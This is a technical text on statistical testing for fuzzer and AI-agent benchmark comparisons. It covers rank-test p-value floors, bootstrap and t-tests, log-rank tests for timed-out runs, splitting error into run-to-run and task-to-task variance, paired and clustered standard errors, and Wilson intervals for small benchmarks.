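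With three runs per fuzzer, one fuzzer's runs can take three of the six ranks in 20 ways. In two of these, every run of one fuzzer ranks above every run of the other, so the two-sided p-value for complete separation is 2/20, or 0.10. A wider gap between the two fuzzers' results doesn't lower the p-value, because the ranks stay the same.

| Runs of each system | Smallest two-sided p-value | Pairs a system must win for p < 0.05 |
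|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | Not possible |
| 4 | 0.029 | 16 of 16 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| 6 | 0.002 | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 77 of 100 (77%) |
| 20 | Under 10⁻¹⁰ | 273 of 400 (68%) |
| 30 | Under 10⁻¹⁶ | 583 of 900 (65%) |

With four runs of each system, the difference is not significant under the U test if the better system loses even one comparison between a run of its own and a run of the other. Schloegel and colleagues found that 22 of the 150 fuzzing papers they reviewed used the U test with five or fewer runs.

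Some software can report a p-value below the smallest one the exact test can give. For larger samples, programs usually replace the exact count with an approximation based on the normal distribution. For complete separation with three runs of each system, the simplest version of this approximation gives p = 0.0495, which seems just significant. The usual correction for small samples raises it to 0.08, and the exact value is 0.10. Even a one-sided test gives exactly 0.05, which isn't below the threshold. Evaluators with fewer than about ten runs should therefore ask for the exact test.

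Adding runs of only one system also lowers the smallest possible two-sided p-value. If a benchmark's maintainers have published 30 runs of a baseline under the same conditions, three runs of a new system can occupy the 33 ranks in 5,456 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.0004. Even with only five baseline runs, it is 0.036.

### Permutation tests

To avoid these problems, Schloegel and colleagues recommend replacing the U test with a permutation test or a bootstrap. They also ask for at least ten runs, which is enough that the floor no longer matters. Neither method helps with only three runs.

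A permutation test works like the U test but uses the actual scores instead of their ranks. The evaluator calculates the difference between the two systems' averages, then reassigns the scores to the systems in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. In the example with agents A and B, 48 of the 252 assignments give a difference of 1 point or more in either direction, so the p-value is 0.19. This is slightly lower than the U test's 0.22 because the permutation test uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

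With three runs of each system, there are still only 20 ways to assign the six runs to the two systems. The observed assignment and the one that swaps the two systems both count as at least as extreme as the observed result, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10, just as with the U test. Comparing medians or some other measure instead of averages doesn't change this minimum.

The 2019 *Hitchhiker's Guide* reports many false alarms from permutation tests with fewer than five runs. When two systems have identical distributions, the false alarm rate of an exact permutation test can't exceed its significance level at any sample size, provided the evaluator counts the observed assignment. The false alarms therefore probably came from how the software calculated the p-values. For example, a program that tries a few thousand random shuffles and counts only those with a gap larger than the observed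 one may report a p-value of zero.

### Bootstrap tests

A bootstrap uses the observed runs to represent all the runs a system could have produced. To compare two systems, the evaluator repeatedly resamples each system's scores with replacement and recalculates the difference between the systems each time. The spread of these differences gives a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the difference counts as significant.

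Resampling from only three runs poorly represents how much results can vary. Drawing three scores with replacement gives only 27 possible ordered samples, and in three of those all the scores are the same. A resampled average cannot fall outside the range of the observed scores, so the method leaves out results that another three runs could easily produce.

The intervals are also too narrow. On average, the variance estimated by resampling is only (n − 1)/n of the true variance, or two thirds with three runs. If two systems are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on either side of the gap will wrongly exclude zero about 18% of the time with three runs of each system, 12% with five and 8% with ten. For agents A and B, this interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, which makes the difference look closer to significant than it was.

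Experiments support this calculation. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) measured false alarms on real reinforcement learning training results and advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than ten runs. In one example, the bootstrap's false alarm rate was about 10%, compared with slightly above 5% for Welch's t-test. In the 2019 guide's simulations, the bootstrap needed more than 40 runs.

Schloegel and colleagues propose a more refined bootstrap for comparing several fuzzers. It resamples a t-statistic, which is the gap divided by its estimated standard error, and this partly corrects for the narrow intervals. But with three different scores, one resample in nine repeats a single score three times and has no spread, so the denominator is often far too small and sometimes zero. With 20 or 30 runs of each fuzzer, the bootstrap is a reasonable choice, particularly for quantities that have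 no standard formula, such as the difference between two medians.

### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test divides the gap between two averages by the gap's estimated standard error:

t = (x̄_B − x̄_A) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here x̄ is a system's average score, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. Software compares t with a distribution that has wider tails than the normal one, to allow for the uncertainty in the two standard deviations. The tails are wider when there are fewer runs. Unlike the original t-test, Welch's version lets the two systems have different spreads.

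For agents A and B, the standard deviations are 0.98 and 1.11 points, so the standard error is √(0.97/5 + 1.23/5) = 0.66 and t is 1.51. The p-value is 0.17, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap is −0.5 to 2.5 points.

The number of runs sets no lower limit on the t-test's p-value. For the two invented fuzzers that were 200 apart, the p-value is below one in a million. Schloegel and colleagues regard that separation as hard to explain if the fuzzers have similar distributions, and they are right when results are normally distributed. But suppose both fuzzers are identical, and each run is equally likely to get past an early check in the target and end near 1,200 or to fail the check and end near 1,000. All three runs of one fuzzer will then end high and all three of the other low in about 3% of experiments (2 × (½)⁶), which is far more often than one in a million.

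The t-test's p-value from three runs is therefore reliable only if the results are roughly normally distributed, and three runs can't confirm that. The rank test's minimum p-value of 0.10 holds for any distribution. An evaluator who wants to use the t-test needs other evidence that results of this kind are roughly normal.

Outliers also affect the t-test. If B's best score were 40.0 instead of 34.2, the gap between the averages would more than double to 2.2 points. But the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.17 to 0.24, because the outlier increases the estimated spread by a larger factor than the gap. The U test's p-value would stay at 0.22.

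### The shape of fuzzing results

Fuzzing results often have outliers like this one. Zhang and colleagues measured spread with both the standard deviation and the quartile coefficient of dispersion. The quartile coefficient is the difference between the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the runs, divided by the sum of those two values. It describes only the middle half of the runs, so it is insensitive to extremes. For a normal distribution, it should be about 0.67 times the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean.

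The table applies this check to the number of inputs that AFL++ tried in about 100 runs per target with a fixed seed.

| Target | Standard deviation (% of mean) | Quartile coefficient if results were normal | Measured quartile coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| openssl | 2.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| lcms | 44.9% | 30.3% | 33.4% |
| mbedtls | 7.9% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| openthread | 9.9% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| sqlite3 | 106.8% | 72.0% | 4.7% |

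The runs on the first two targets are roughly consistent with a normal distribution. On sqlite3, the middle half of the runs lay within about 5% of their midpoint, but the standard deviation was larger than the mean because a few runs tried far more inputs than the rest. An average of 20 sqlite3 runs would depend mostly on how many of these unusual runs it happened to include.

Results can also cluster around several values. On the researchers' own server, 100 runs without any target code were consistent with a normal distribution (p = 0.68 in the Shapiro-Wilk test, where a low value indicates a departure from normality). In Google's cloud, 65 runs failed the test (p = 0.03), and their plot had several small peaks. Zhang and colleagues chose the U test for their own comparisons because fuzzing data are often not normally distributed.

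### The shape of benchmark totals

An AI system's total on a large benchmark has a much more symmetric distribution, because it adds up the results of hundreds of tasks. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for the exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time for a random event such as a program's first failure. If tasks succeed or fail independently, the skewness of a benchmark total is at most 1 divided by its standard deviation, counted in tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points on 500 tasks is 7.5 tasks, so the skewness is at most about 0.13.

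The normality check by Bjarnason and colleagues is consistent with this, though it is weak evidence by itself. Only one of their 12 configurations, DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent at its recommended temperature, failed the Shapiro-Wilk test (p = 0.016). Its worst run was 2.6 points below its average of 31.4%, while its best was only 1.0 above. But even if the scores of all 12 configurations were normally distributed, at least one would fail at the 5% level 46% of the time.

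The 11 passes don't prove much either, because with ten values the normality test passes even exponential data about half the time. A better reason to trust the t-test here is that totals over hundreds of independent tasks must be nearly normal.

That reason fails when one fault ruins many tasks at once or a few tasks determine most of the score. Total scores may then be as irregular as fuzzing results, and evaluators should treat them the same way.

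### How much the rank test gives up

Statisticians compare tests by their asymptotic relative efficiency, which is the ratio of the sample sizes that two tests need for the same power when samples are large and differences small. For the rank test compared with the t-test, when the two systems' results differ by a shift, it is

12σ² (∫ f(x)² dx)²,

where f is the probability density of the results and σ their standard deviation. For a normal distribution this is 3/π, or about 0.955. The t-test can therefore achieve with about 95 runs what takes the rank test 100.

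| Shape of the results | Efficiency of the rank test compared with the t-test |
|---|---|
| Least favourable shape possible | 0.864 |
| Normal | 0.955 |
| Uniform (all values in a range equally likely) | 1.0 |
| Double exponential (symmetric, with heavy tails) | 1.5 |
| Exponential (strongly skewed) | 3.0 |

The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proved in 1956 that the rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test is at least 0.864 for any shape of distribution. It has no upper limit. The rank test therefore needs at most 16% more runs than the t-test, while the t-test can need three times as many runs as the rank test when results are strongly skewed.

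This makes the rank test the better default for fuzzers when each has ten or more runs. For an AI benchmark with hundreds of tasks, Welch's t-test is preferable. Its gain in power is small: if it needs 36 runs to detect a 1-point gap, a rank test would need about 38. More importantly, its p-value has no floor when there are few runs, and it gives an interval in percentage points, the unit people use to make decisions about AI systems.

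The evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results, because running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value raises the rate of false alarms. If the two tests lead to different conclusions, the result is close to the significance threshold or the scores include an outlier, so the individual scores are worth checking.

Both tests use one total per run. They measure whether a system would score higher again on the same tasks. Claims about other tasks require tests that use task-by-task results.

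### Runs that reach the time limit

Some results are yes-or-no rather than scores, such as whether a run finds a particular bug. Paaßen and colleagues recommend Fisher's exact test for these results, with the odds ratio as the effect size. Fisher's test counts arrangements much as the U test does, but it compares how many runs of each fuzzer succeeded. The odds ratio is one fuzzer's odds of success divided by the other's.

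When the score is the time taken to find a bug, some runs reach the time limit without finding it. Kim and colleagues argue that the U test is unsuitable here, because entering 24 hours for a failed run understates the time it needed, and leaving the run out discards a real result. They propose the log-rank test from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen. Each time a fuzzer finds the bug, the test compares the number of finds with the number expected from the runs still searching.

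Their example shows that the choice of test can change the conclusion. They ran the directed fuzzers DAFL and AFLGo 160 times each on a bug in the program swftophp. DAFL's median time was 703 seconds and AFLGo's was 1,066, but DAFL failed to find the bug within 24 hours in 17 runs and AFLGo in only one. When the failed runs were entered as 24 hours, the U test gave p = 0.014 in DAFL's favour. The log-rank test found no significant difference, with p above 0.5.

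The time limit has little effect on the U test here. Any run that finished was faster than any run that didn't, so the order is unknown only when neither run finished, which applies to 17 of the 25,600 pairs. The two tests disagree mainly because the U test depends on which fuzzer was faster in most pairs, while the log-rank test gives more weight to the slow runs, where AFLGo did better.

Fisher's exact test gives a third answer. Applied to the 143 successes for DAFL and 159 for AFLGo, it favours AFLGo, with a p-value of about 0.0001 and an odds ratio of 19. DAFL is usually faster but less reliable than AFLGo, so someone who runs a fuzzer for ten minutes after every change to a program may prefer DAFL, while someone who has a full day and must find the bug should choose AFLGo.

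Kim and colleagues also recommend a cactus plot, which sorts each fuzzer's times from shortest to longest, because it shows both patterns at once. If all runs had the same time limit, an evaluator can report the number of failures, the plot, and the U test with failures ranked last. If the time limits differed, so that the order of many pairs is unknown, the log-rank test is better.

### Reporting the difference with an interval

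The evaluator should report a confidence interval with every p-value, to show how large the difference might be. For agents A and B, a full report could read: "B solved 1.0 percentage point more tasks than A on average (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5; five runs each; Welch's t-test, p = 0.17). B scored higher in 76% of run pairs." A reader can see from this report, but not from "no significant difference" alone, that B may be slightly worse than A or more than 2 points better, and that the experiment was too small to tell which.

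An interval based on ranks suits skewed results better. The evaluator subtracts each of A's scores from each of B's, which gives 25 differences in the example. Their median, known as the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, is 1.0 point. The interval runs from the third-smallest difference, −1.0, to the third-largest, 2.8. The evaluator counts in to the third because, with five runs of each system, a U test is significant only if there are at most two lost pairs. The interval's confidence level is 96.8%, since only certain levels are possible with so few runs. With ten runs of each system, the evaluator would count in to the 24th of the 100 differences from each end.

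The rank-based interval again assumes that the two distributions have the same shape. If the shapes clearly differ, the evaluator can report both medians, each with its own interval, and use Â12 to describe how often one system beats the other. Evaluators who compare systems on many targets should report the difference and its interval for each target and correct the p-values for the number of comparisons.

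A report of a fuzzer's results should also state how long the runs lasted, because a significant difference can reverse as the runs continue. Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast on nm, starting from three seed files sampled from real programs. After six hours, AFLFast had found a median of four crashing inputs and AFL had found none in any run (p < 10⁻¹³). After 24 hours, AFL led by 14 to 8 (p = 0.0001).

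## Allowing for the choice of tasks

Repeated runs can show that one AI system beats another on a benchmark's own tasks, but not that it would win on other tasks of the same kind. Extra runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which tasks the benchmark's creators happened to pick. Suppose agent B leads agent A by 2 percentage points over ten runs each on 500 coding tasks, and each agent's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. Testing whether B is better on these 500 tasks gives a p-value of about 0.003, but testing whether B is better on tasks like them gives about 0.23.

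### Two kinds of claim

Researchers usually compare fuzzers one target at a time. When Klees and colleagues reported that AFLFast found more crashing inputs than AFL on nm, the claim was about nm, and 30 runs of each fuzzer on nm were enough to support it. An AI benchmark score averages hundreds of pass-or-fail tasks, and few readers care about any one of them. Readers take a score on SWE-bench Verified as a measure of how well an agent fixes software issues in general, but the benchmark's 500 issues are only a sample of those. The fuzzing recipe measures variation between runs but not between tasks, which is its main limitation for AI systems.

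A **fixed-benchmark claim** is that one system is better on the benchmark's own tasks, meaning that it would have the higher average after unlimited runs on them. A **new-task claim** is that one system is better on tasks of the kind the benchmark samples.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, it separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across a broader population of similar questions.

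*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the source of the usual method for putting error bars on language model benchmarks. It treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population, so its error bars apply to new-task claims. Most studies of repeated runs instead give error bars for fixed-benchmark claims. Two papers can therefore report very different error bars for the same score and both be right.

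Targets are to fuzzers what tasks are to AI systems, so a researcher who says that one fuzzer is better in general is also making a claim about targets that weren't tested. Winning on seven targets out of ten is weak evidence for that claim, because ten fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 34% of the time. More runs on the same ten targets can make each win more certain, but the sample still contains only ten targets.

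### The variance formula

Suppose a system solves task i with probability pᵢ. Across all the tasks the benchmark could have included, these probabilities have mean μ and variance σ_b². The evaluator picks a task at random, runs the system on it R times and records the share of runs that succeed.

This share varies for two reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, which contributes a variance of σ_b². Luck also plays a part: for a task with probability pᵢ, the share has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R. If μ_w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all tasks, luck contributes μ_w/R on average. The law of total variance says that the two contributions add up, so the share has a variance of σ_b² + μ_w/R. The benchmark score is the average of N such shares. If the tasks are independent, its variance is

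Var = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N.

This is the variance for a new-task claim. More runs per task reduce only the μ_w term, while more tasks reduce both terms. For a fixed-benchmark claim, the tasks can't change, so σ_b² drops out and the variance is μ_w/(NR).

An evaluator can work out both parts from the run-to-run standard deviation σ and the score. With a single run, σ² = μ_w/N, so μ_w = Nσ². The two parts always add up to μ(1 − μ), which the evaluator can estimate from the score.

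For example, in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 on nano-agent solved 63.5% of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The total variance is therefore 0.232, of which μ_w is 0.061 and σ_b² is 0.171. Ten runs lower the standard error for these 500 tasks from 1.1 points to 0.35. They lower the standard error for new tasks only from 2.2 points to 1.9, and more runs would barely reduce it further.

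### Why pooling the attempts goes wrong

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts for 16 models from five providers. In March 2026, they collected the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Each model wrote ten Python solutions to each problem, five with a detailed prompt and five with a minimal one. They set the temperature to 0.3 for every model that accepted the setting and used LeetCode's own judge to check whether each solution passed.

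The researchers dropped one problem because a provider returned no answers to it, which left 99 problems and 15,840 judged attempts. Two models had settings that were inconsistent or beyond the researchers' control, so the medians below cover the other 14. Unless stated otherwise, the results are for the detailed prompt.

Five runs of 99 problems give 495 attempts per model, but the attempts are not all independent. The table compares the width, in percentage points, of a pooled interval that treats them as independent with the widths of the correct 95% intervals for the two claims.

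| Model | Score | Pooled attempts | New problems | These 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

The pooled interval is too narrow for a claim about new tasks, by a factor of 2.05 for the median model. Five attempts at one problem all share its difficulty, so they give much less information about other problems than attempts at five different problems would. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true score for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. For a claim about a fixed benchmark, the pooled interval is too wide, by a median factor of 1.96, because it counts differences in difficulty between problems as if they changed from run to run.

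The size of both errors depends on the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance of a single attempt that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w).

The pooled interval is too narrow for new tasks by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1)ρ) and too wide for the fixed benchmark by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). The median ρ was 0.744, so with five runs both factors are about 2. The first factor grows with the number of runs, and with 20 runs the pooled interval would be almost four times too narrow for new tasks.

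### How much repetition can help a single score

If an evaluator could make an unlimited number of runs, the variance for new tasks would fall from (σ_b² + μ_w)/N to σ_b²/N. The ratio of these two values is a ceiling on what repetition can achieve:

ceiling = 1 + μ_w/σ_b².

Zhou and colleagues found ceilings from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, with a median of 1.34. The width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by 14% and Gemini 3 Flash's by 23%. Five runs would achieve most of this reduction, narrowing the median model's interval by 11%.

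The ceiling was low because few problems had results that varied between runs. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Miller had illustrated the benefit of repetition with an imaginary benchmark on which the probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ceiling for that benchmark is 3, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 42%.

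The median ceiling was similar with the minimal prompt, at 1.29, and was between 1.25 and 1.44 in 90% of random subsets of 50 problems. But Zhou and colleagues warn that their figures come from one benchmark at one temperature. Evaluators who study repeated attempts often use temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0, which may make the answers more variable. A benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would also have a higher ceiling. The problems were the newest ones, not a random sample from a defined population, so even the correct interval for new problems is an idealization.

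The ceiling differs between the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The formula gives 1.35 for Devstral-2 on nano-agent, almost the same as the LeetCode median. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym scored 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The formula gives 2.0 for that agent, so unlimited runs would narrow its interval by 29%.

Lowering the temperature isn't a substitute for repeated runs. Suppose the questions in Miller's imaginary benchmark are true-or-false and the model answers each with a single token. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability of success becomes 0 or 1. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The final variance is three times what the evaluator could have reached by averaging many answers to each question at the original temperature.

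### Dividing a budget between runs and tasks

Suppose that creating and checking a new task costs c_p and each attempt at it costs c_g. A benchmark with N tasks and R runs then costs N(c_p + R·c_g). For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

(σ_b² + μ_w/R)(c_p + R·c_g).

Multiplying this out gives one term that grows with R, σ_b²·c_g·R, and one that shrinks, μ_w·c_p/R. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives a formula from Zhou and colleagues for the most precise number of runs:

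R* = √(μ_w·c_p / (σ_b²·c_g)).

The paper offers its formula as an illustration, not a rule, because real costs vary between problems and models. On its benchmark, the best number of runs per problem, R*, is about 0.53 × √(c_p/c_g), where c_p is the cost of a new problem and c_g is the cost of an attempt. If a new problem costs 88 times as much as an attempt, five runs are best. If new problems are free, the evaluator should run each problem once and spend the whole budget on adding more. The formula gives one run when a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, but because runs come in whole numbers, a second run is worth its cost only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much.

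Choosing the wrong number of runs usually does little harm. Zhou and colleagues calculate that making five runs when 16 would be best widens the interval by only 1.3%, and making five when 1.6 would be best widens it by 9%. They think the main reason to make a second or third run on this benchmark is to measure μ_w, which an evaluator needs to calculate the interval for a fixed-benchmark claim and can't estimate from a single run of each problem. They advise making a pilot of two or three runs and using the rest of the budget for more problems.

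Many evaluators use an existing benchmark but lack the budget to run all of it. Because the tasks are already written, it is better to add tasks before adding runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 attempts, in which the variance between tasks (σ_b²) is five times the mean variance within tasks (μ_w). Attempting 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than attempting 10 tasks 40 times each. Once evaluators have used every task, they can improve precision only by adding runs.

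### Intraclass correlation is not a measure of steadiness

Mustahsan and colleagues suggest reporting the intraclass correlation with every score, to measure how consistently an agent behaves. They tested agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times. The table shows four of the results, all for models with web search. The last column, μ_w, is calculated from their published figures.

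| Benchmark | Model | Score | ρ | μ_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.044 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.063 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.089 |

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's answers to a given question varied more than GPT-4o's, with μ_w about twice as high. The researchers nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent, because its ρ is also twice as high. GPT-4o's ρ was lower because it failed almost every question, so its results differed little between questions. The intraclass correlation is useful for working out how far wrong a pooled interval is, but to compare two systems' consistency, an evaluator should report μ_w or the run-to-run standard deviation.

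Mustahsan and colleagues also advise making 8 to 16 attempts per question, or at least 32 on complex tasks, because their estimates of ρ kept falling up to those numbers. Most of that fall comes from estimating σ_b² from the spread of the questions' average scores, which also includes a contribution of μ_w/R from luck. For GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions, this contribution should raise ρ from 0.63 to 0.69 when there are only two attempts, and they found 0.69. Zhou and colleagues subtract it and find that two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate.

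The standard error formula in the paper by Mustahsan and colleagues pools all attempts. It would give a margin of 1.4 points either way for GPT-4o's score of 22.7% on the easiest GAIA questions. But the interval they report is 8.7 points either way. This matches a calculation from the average score on each of the 53 questions, and it is the right interval for generalizing to new questions.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

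When two systems attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. Miller therefore recommends a paired analysis, in which the evaluator calculates the difference between the systems on each task and then the standard error of the average difference.

Suppose agents A and B each make one run of 500 tasks, with these results:

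| | B solved | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved | 77 | 80 |
| A failed | 90 | 253 |

A solved 157 tasks (31.4%) and B solved 167 (33.4%). B's result minus A's is +1 on the 90 tasks that only B solved, −1 on the 80 that only A solved, and 0 on the other 330. These differences average 10/500, or 2 points. Their variance is the average of the squared differences minus the square of the average, which is 170/500 − 0.02² = 0.3396. The standard error is √(0.3396/500), or 2.6 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 3.0 points. The paired 95% interval runs from −3.1 to 7.1 points, so one run of each agent gives little evidence of which is better.

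Now suppose that each agent makes ten runs, the gap is still 2 points, and σ is 1.5 points for both. The calculation for the two claims goes like this:

1. For these 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap is 1.5 × √(2/10), or 0.67 points. The gap is 3.0 standard errors, so p is about 0.003. The 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 3.3 points. (A Welch's t-test that estimates σ from the same 20 runs would give a p-value of about 0.008.)
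2. For new tasks, the evaluator needs to know how much B's true advantage varies from task to task. Each agent's μ_w is 500 × 0.015², or 0.1125, so luck accounts for 0.225 of the one-run variance of 0.3396. The remaining 0.1146 is variation between tasks.
3. Ten runs divide the luck by ten, so the variance per task is 0.1146 + 0.0225 = 0.1371. The standard error is √(0.1371/500), or about 1.7 points. The gap is 1.2 standard errors, so p is about 0.23, and the interval runs from −1.2 to 5.2 points.

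Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the p-value would be 0.19. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap on new tasks, the evaluator would need about 2,700 tasks with ten runs of each agent, or about 6,700 tasks with one run of each.

Pooling gives the wrong answer here too. If the evaluator matched up the 5,000 attempts by each agent and treated the pairs as independent, the standard error would be 0.82 points and p would be about 0.015. This p-value is five times too high for the fixed-benchmark claim and too low for the new-task claim, where it makes weak evidence look significant.

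### Repetition helps comparisons more than single scores

In this example, ten runs lowered the standard error for new tasks by more than a third, from 2.6 points to 1.7. For a single score on the LeetCode benchmark, repeated runs could lower it by only about 14%. They help a paired comparison more because pairing cancels much of the variation between tasks but none of the luck, so luck makes up more of the remaining error.

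Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, variation between runs was typically larger than variation between tasks. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from variation between runs.

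The effect is strongest when the systems are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from luck. Averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer per task. A developer who tests small changes to one agent can therefore learn a lot from repeated runs, even about new tasks.

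Evaluators planning a comparison should put the paired quantities into the budget formula and include the cost of running both systems. For agents A and B, the best number of runs is about √(c_p/c_g), almost twice the number for a single LeetCode score. If a new task costs 88 times as much as an attempt, that means about nine runs of each agent instead of five.

### Which paired test to use

With one run of each system, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend. It uses only the tasks that one system solves and the other doesn't, and checks whether they split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. For agents A and B, a split of 90 to 80 gives a p-value of 0.49.

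McNemar's test suits the new-task claim. It is too conservative for the fixed-benchmark claim, because it treats the stable differences between tasks as noise. Its standard error is the 2.6 points calculated above, while run-to-run variation alone gives a standard error of only 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, when each agent is run once. Estimating that smaller figure takes at least two runs of each agent, which is another reason to repeat runs.

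With several runs of each system, the evaluator should first reduce the results to one number per task: the share of attempts that B solved minus the share that A solved. If B solves a task in seven runs of ten and A in three, the number is 0.4. The standard deviation of the 500 numbers, divided by √500, is the standard error for new tasks, so there is no need to separate luck from difficulty. Three tests can then use these numbers:

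- A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. It works well with hundreds of tasks.
- A bootstrap by task draws 500 tasks at random with replacement and keeps all the runs of each chosen task together.
- A permutation test by task swaps the labels A and B on each task with probability one half.

The evaluator must resample or swap whole tasks. Drawing single attempts from the pool of 5,000 repeats the pooling mistake. Zhou and colleagues use a bootstrap that draws tasks and then draws runs within each task. This counts some of the variation between runs twice, but in their simulations it widened the intervals by less than 5%.

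For the fixed-benchmark claim, the evaluator can use Welch's t-test or the unpaired rank test to compare one system's ten total scores with the other's. Pairing by task adds nothing here, because one system's luck on a task is independent of the other's.

### Tasks that share a source

The variance formula assumes that tasks are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks. A reading test may have 16 questions about one passage, and a system that misinterprets the passage will get many of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat the groups, rather than the tasks, as independent. To compare two systems, the evaluator subtracts the average difference in score from each task's difference and adds up the results within each group. The evaluator then squares the group totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks.

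The correction can be large. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for this clustering raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Treating the DROP questions as independent would be much like pooling repeated attempts at one task. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions in 1,045 groups, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school mathematics problems by changing details such as names and numbers in a template. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the score for the whole collection only 51% of the time.

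SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, but tasks from the same project are much less alike than tasks from the same template. Qiu examined 129 public submissions and found that differences between projects explained only 3.4% of the variance in the median submission's results. Even a small correlation matters when groups are large, because having m tasks per group multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between tasks in the same group. If each project contributed 42 tasks, the standard error of a single agent's score would be about 1.5 times as large for a claim about new projects as for one about new issues in the same 12. The 1.7 points for agents A and B therefore applies only to new issues in these projects, mixed in the same proportions.

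Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates. When whole projects were resampled, the intervals contained it 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, since a single project gives no information about how projects differ. An evaluator with few groups can instead estimate ρ from earlier results on the full benchmark and widen the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With this correction, the intervals for pass@1 contained the true value close to 95% of the time on both benchmarks, but the correction didn't work for pass@16.

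### Benchmarks with few tasks

Many benchmarks have fewer than a hundred tasks, because experts have to write and check each one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow for benchmarks this small. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that averages of many independent values are roughly normally distributed. The approximation is poor when there are few values. In simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

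The problem is worst when the solve rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. A bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample also contains 20 successes. If the model solves 18, the formula gives an interval from 77% to an impossible 103%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For a share p̂ of N tasks and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

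(p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N).

The 95% Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for 20 successes out of 20, and 70% to 97% for 18. The Bayesian interval, which assumes beforehand that every accuracy is equally likely, is almost the same. Both intervals apply to one attempt per task. An evaluator with several runs should not use the total number of attempts as N in the formula.

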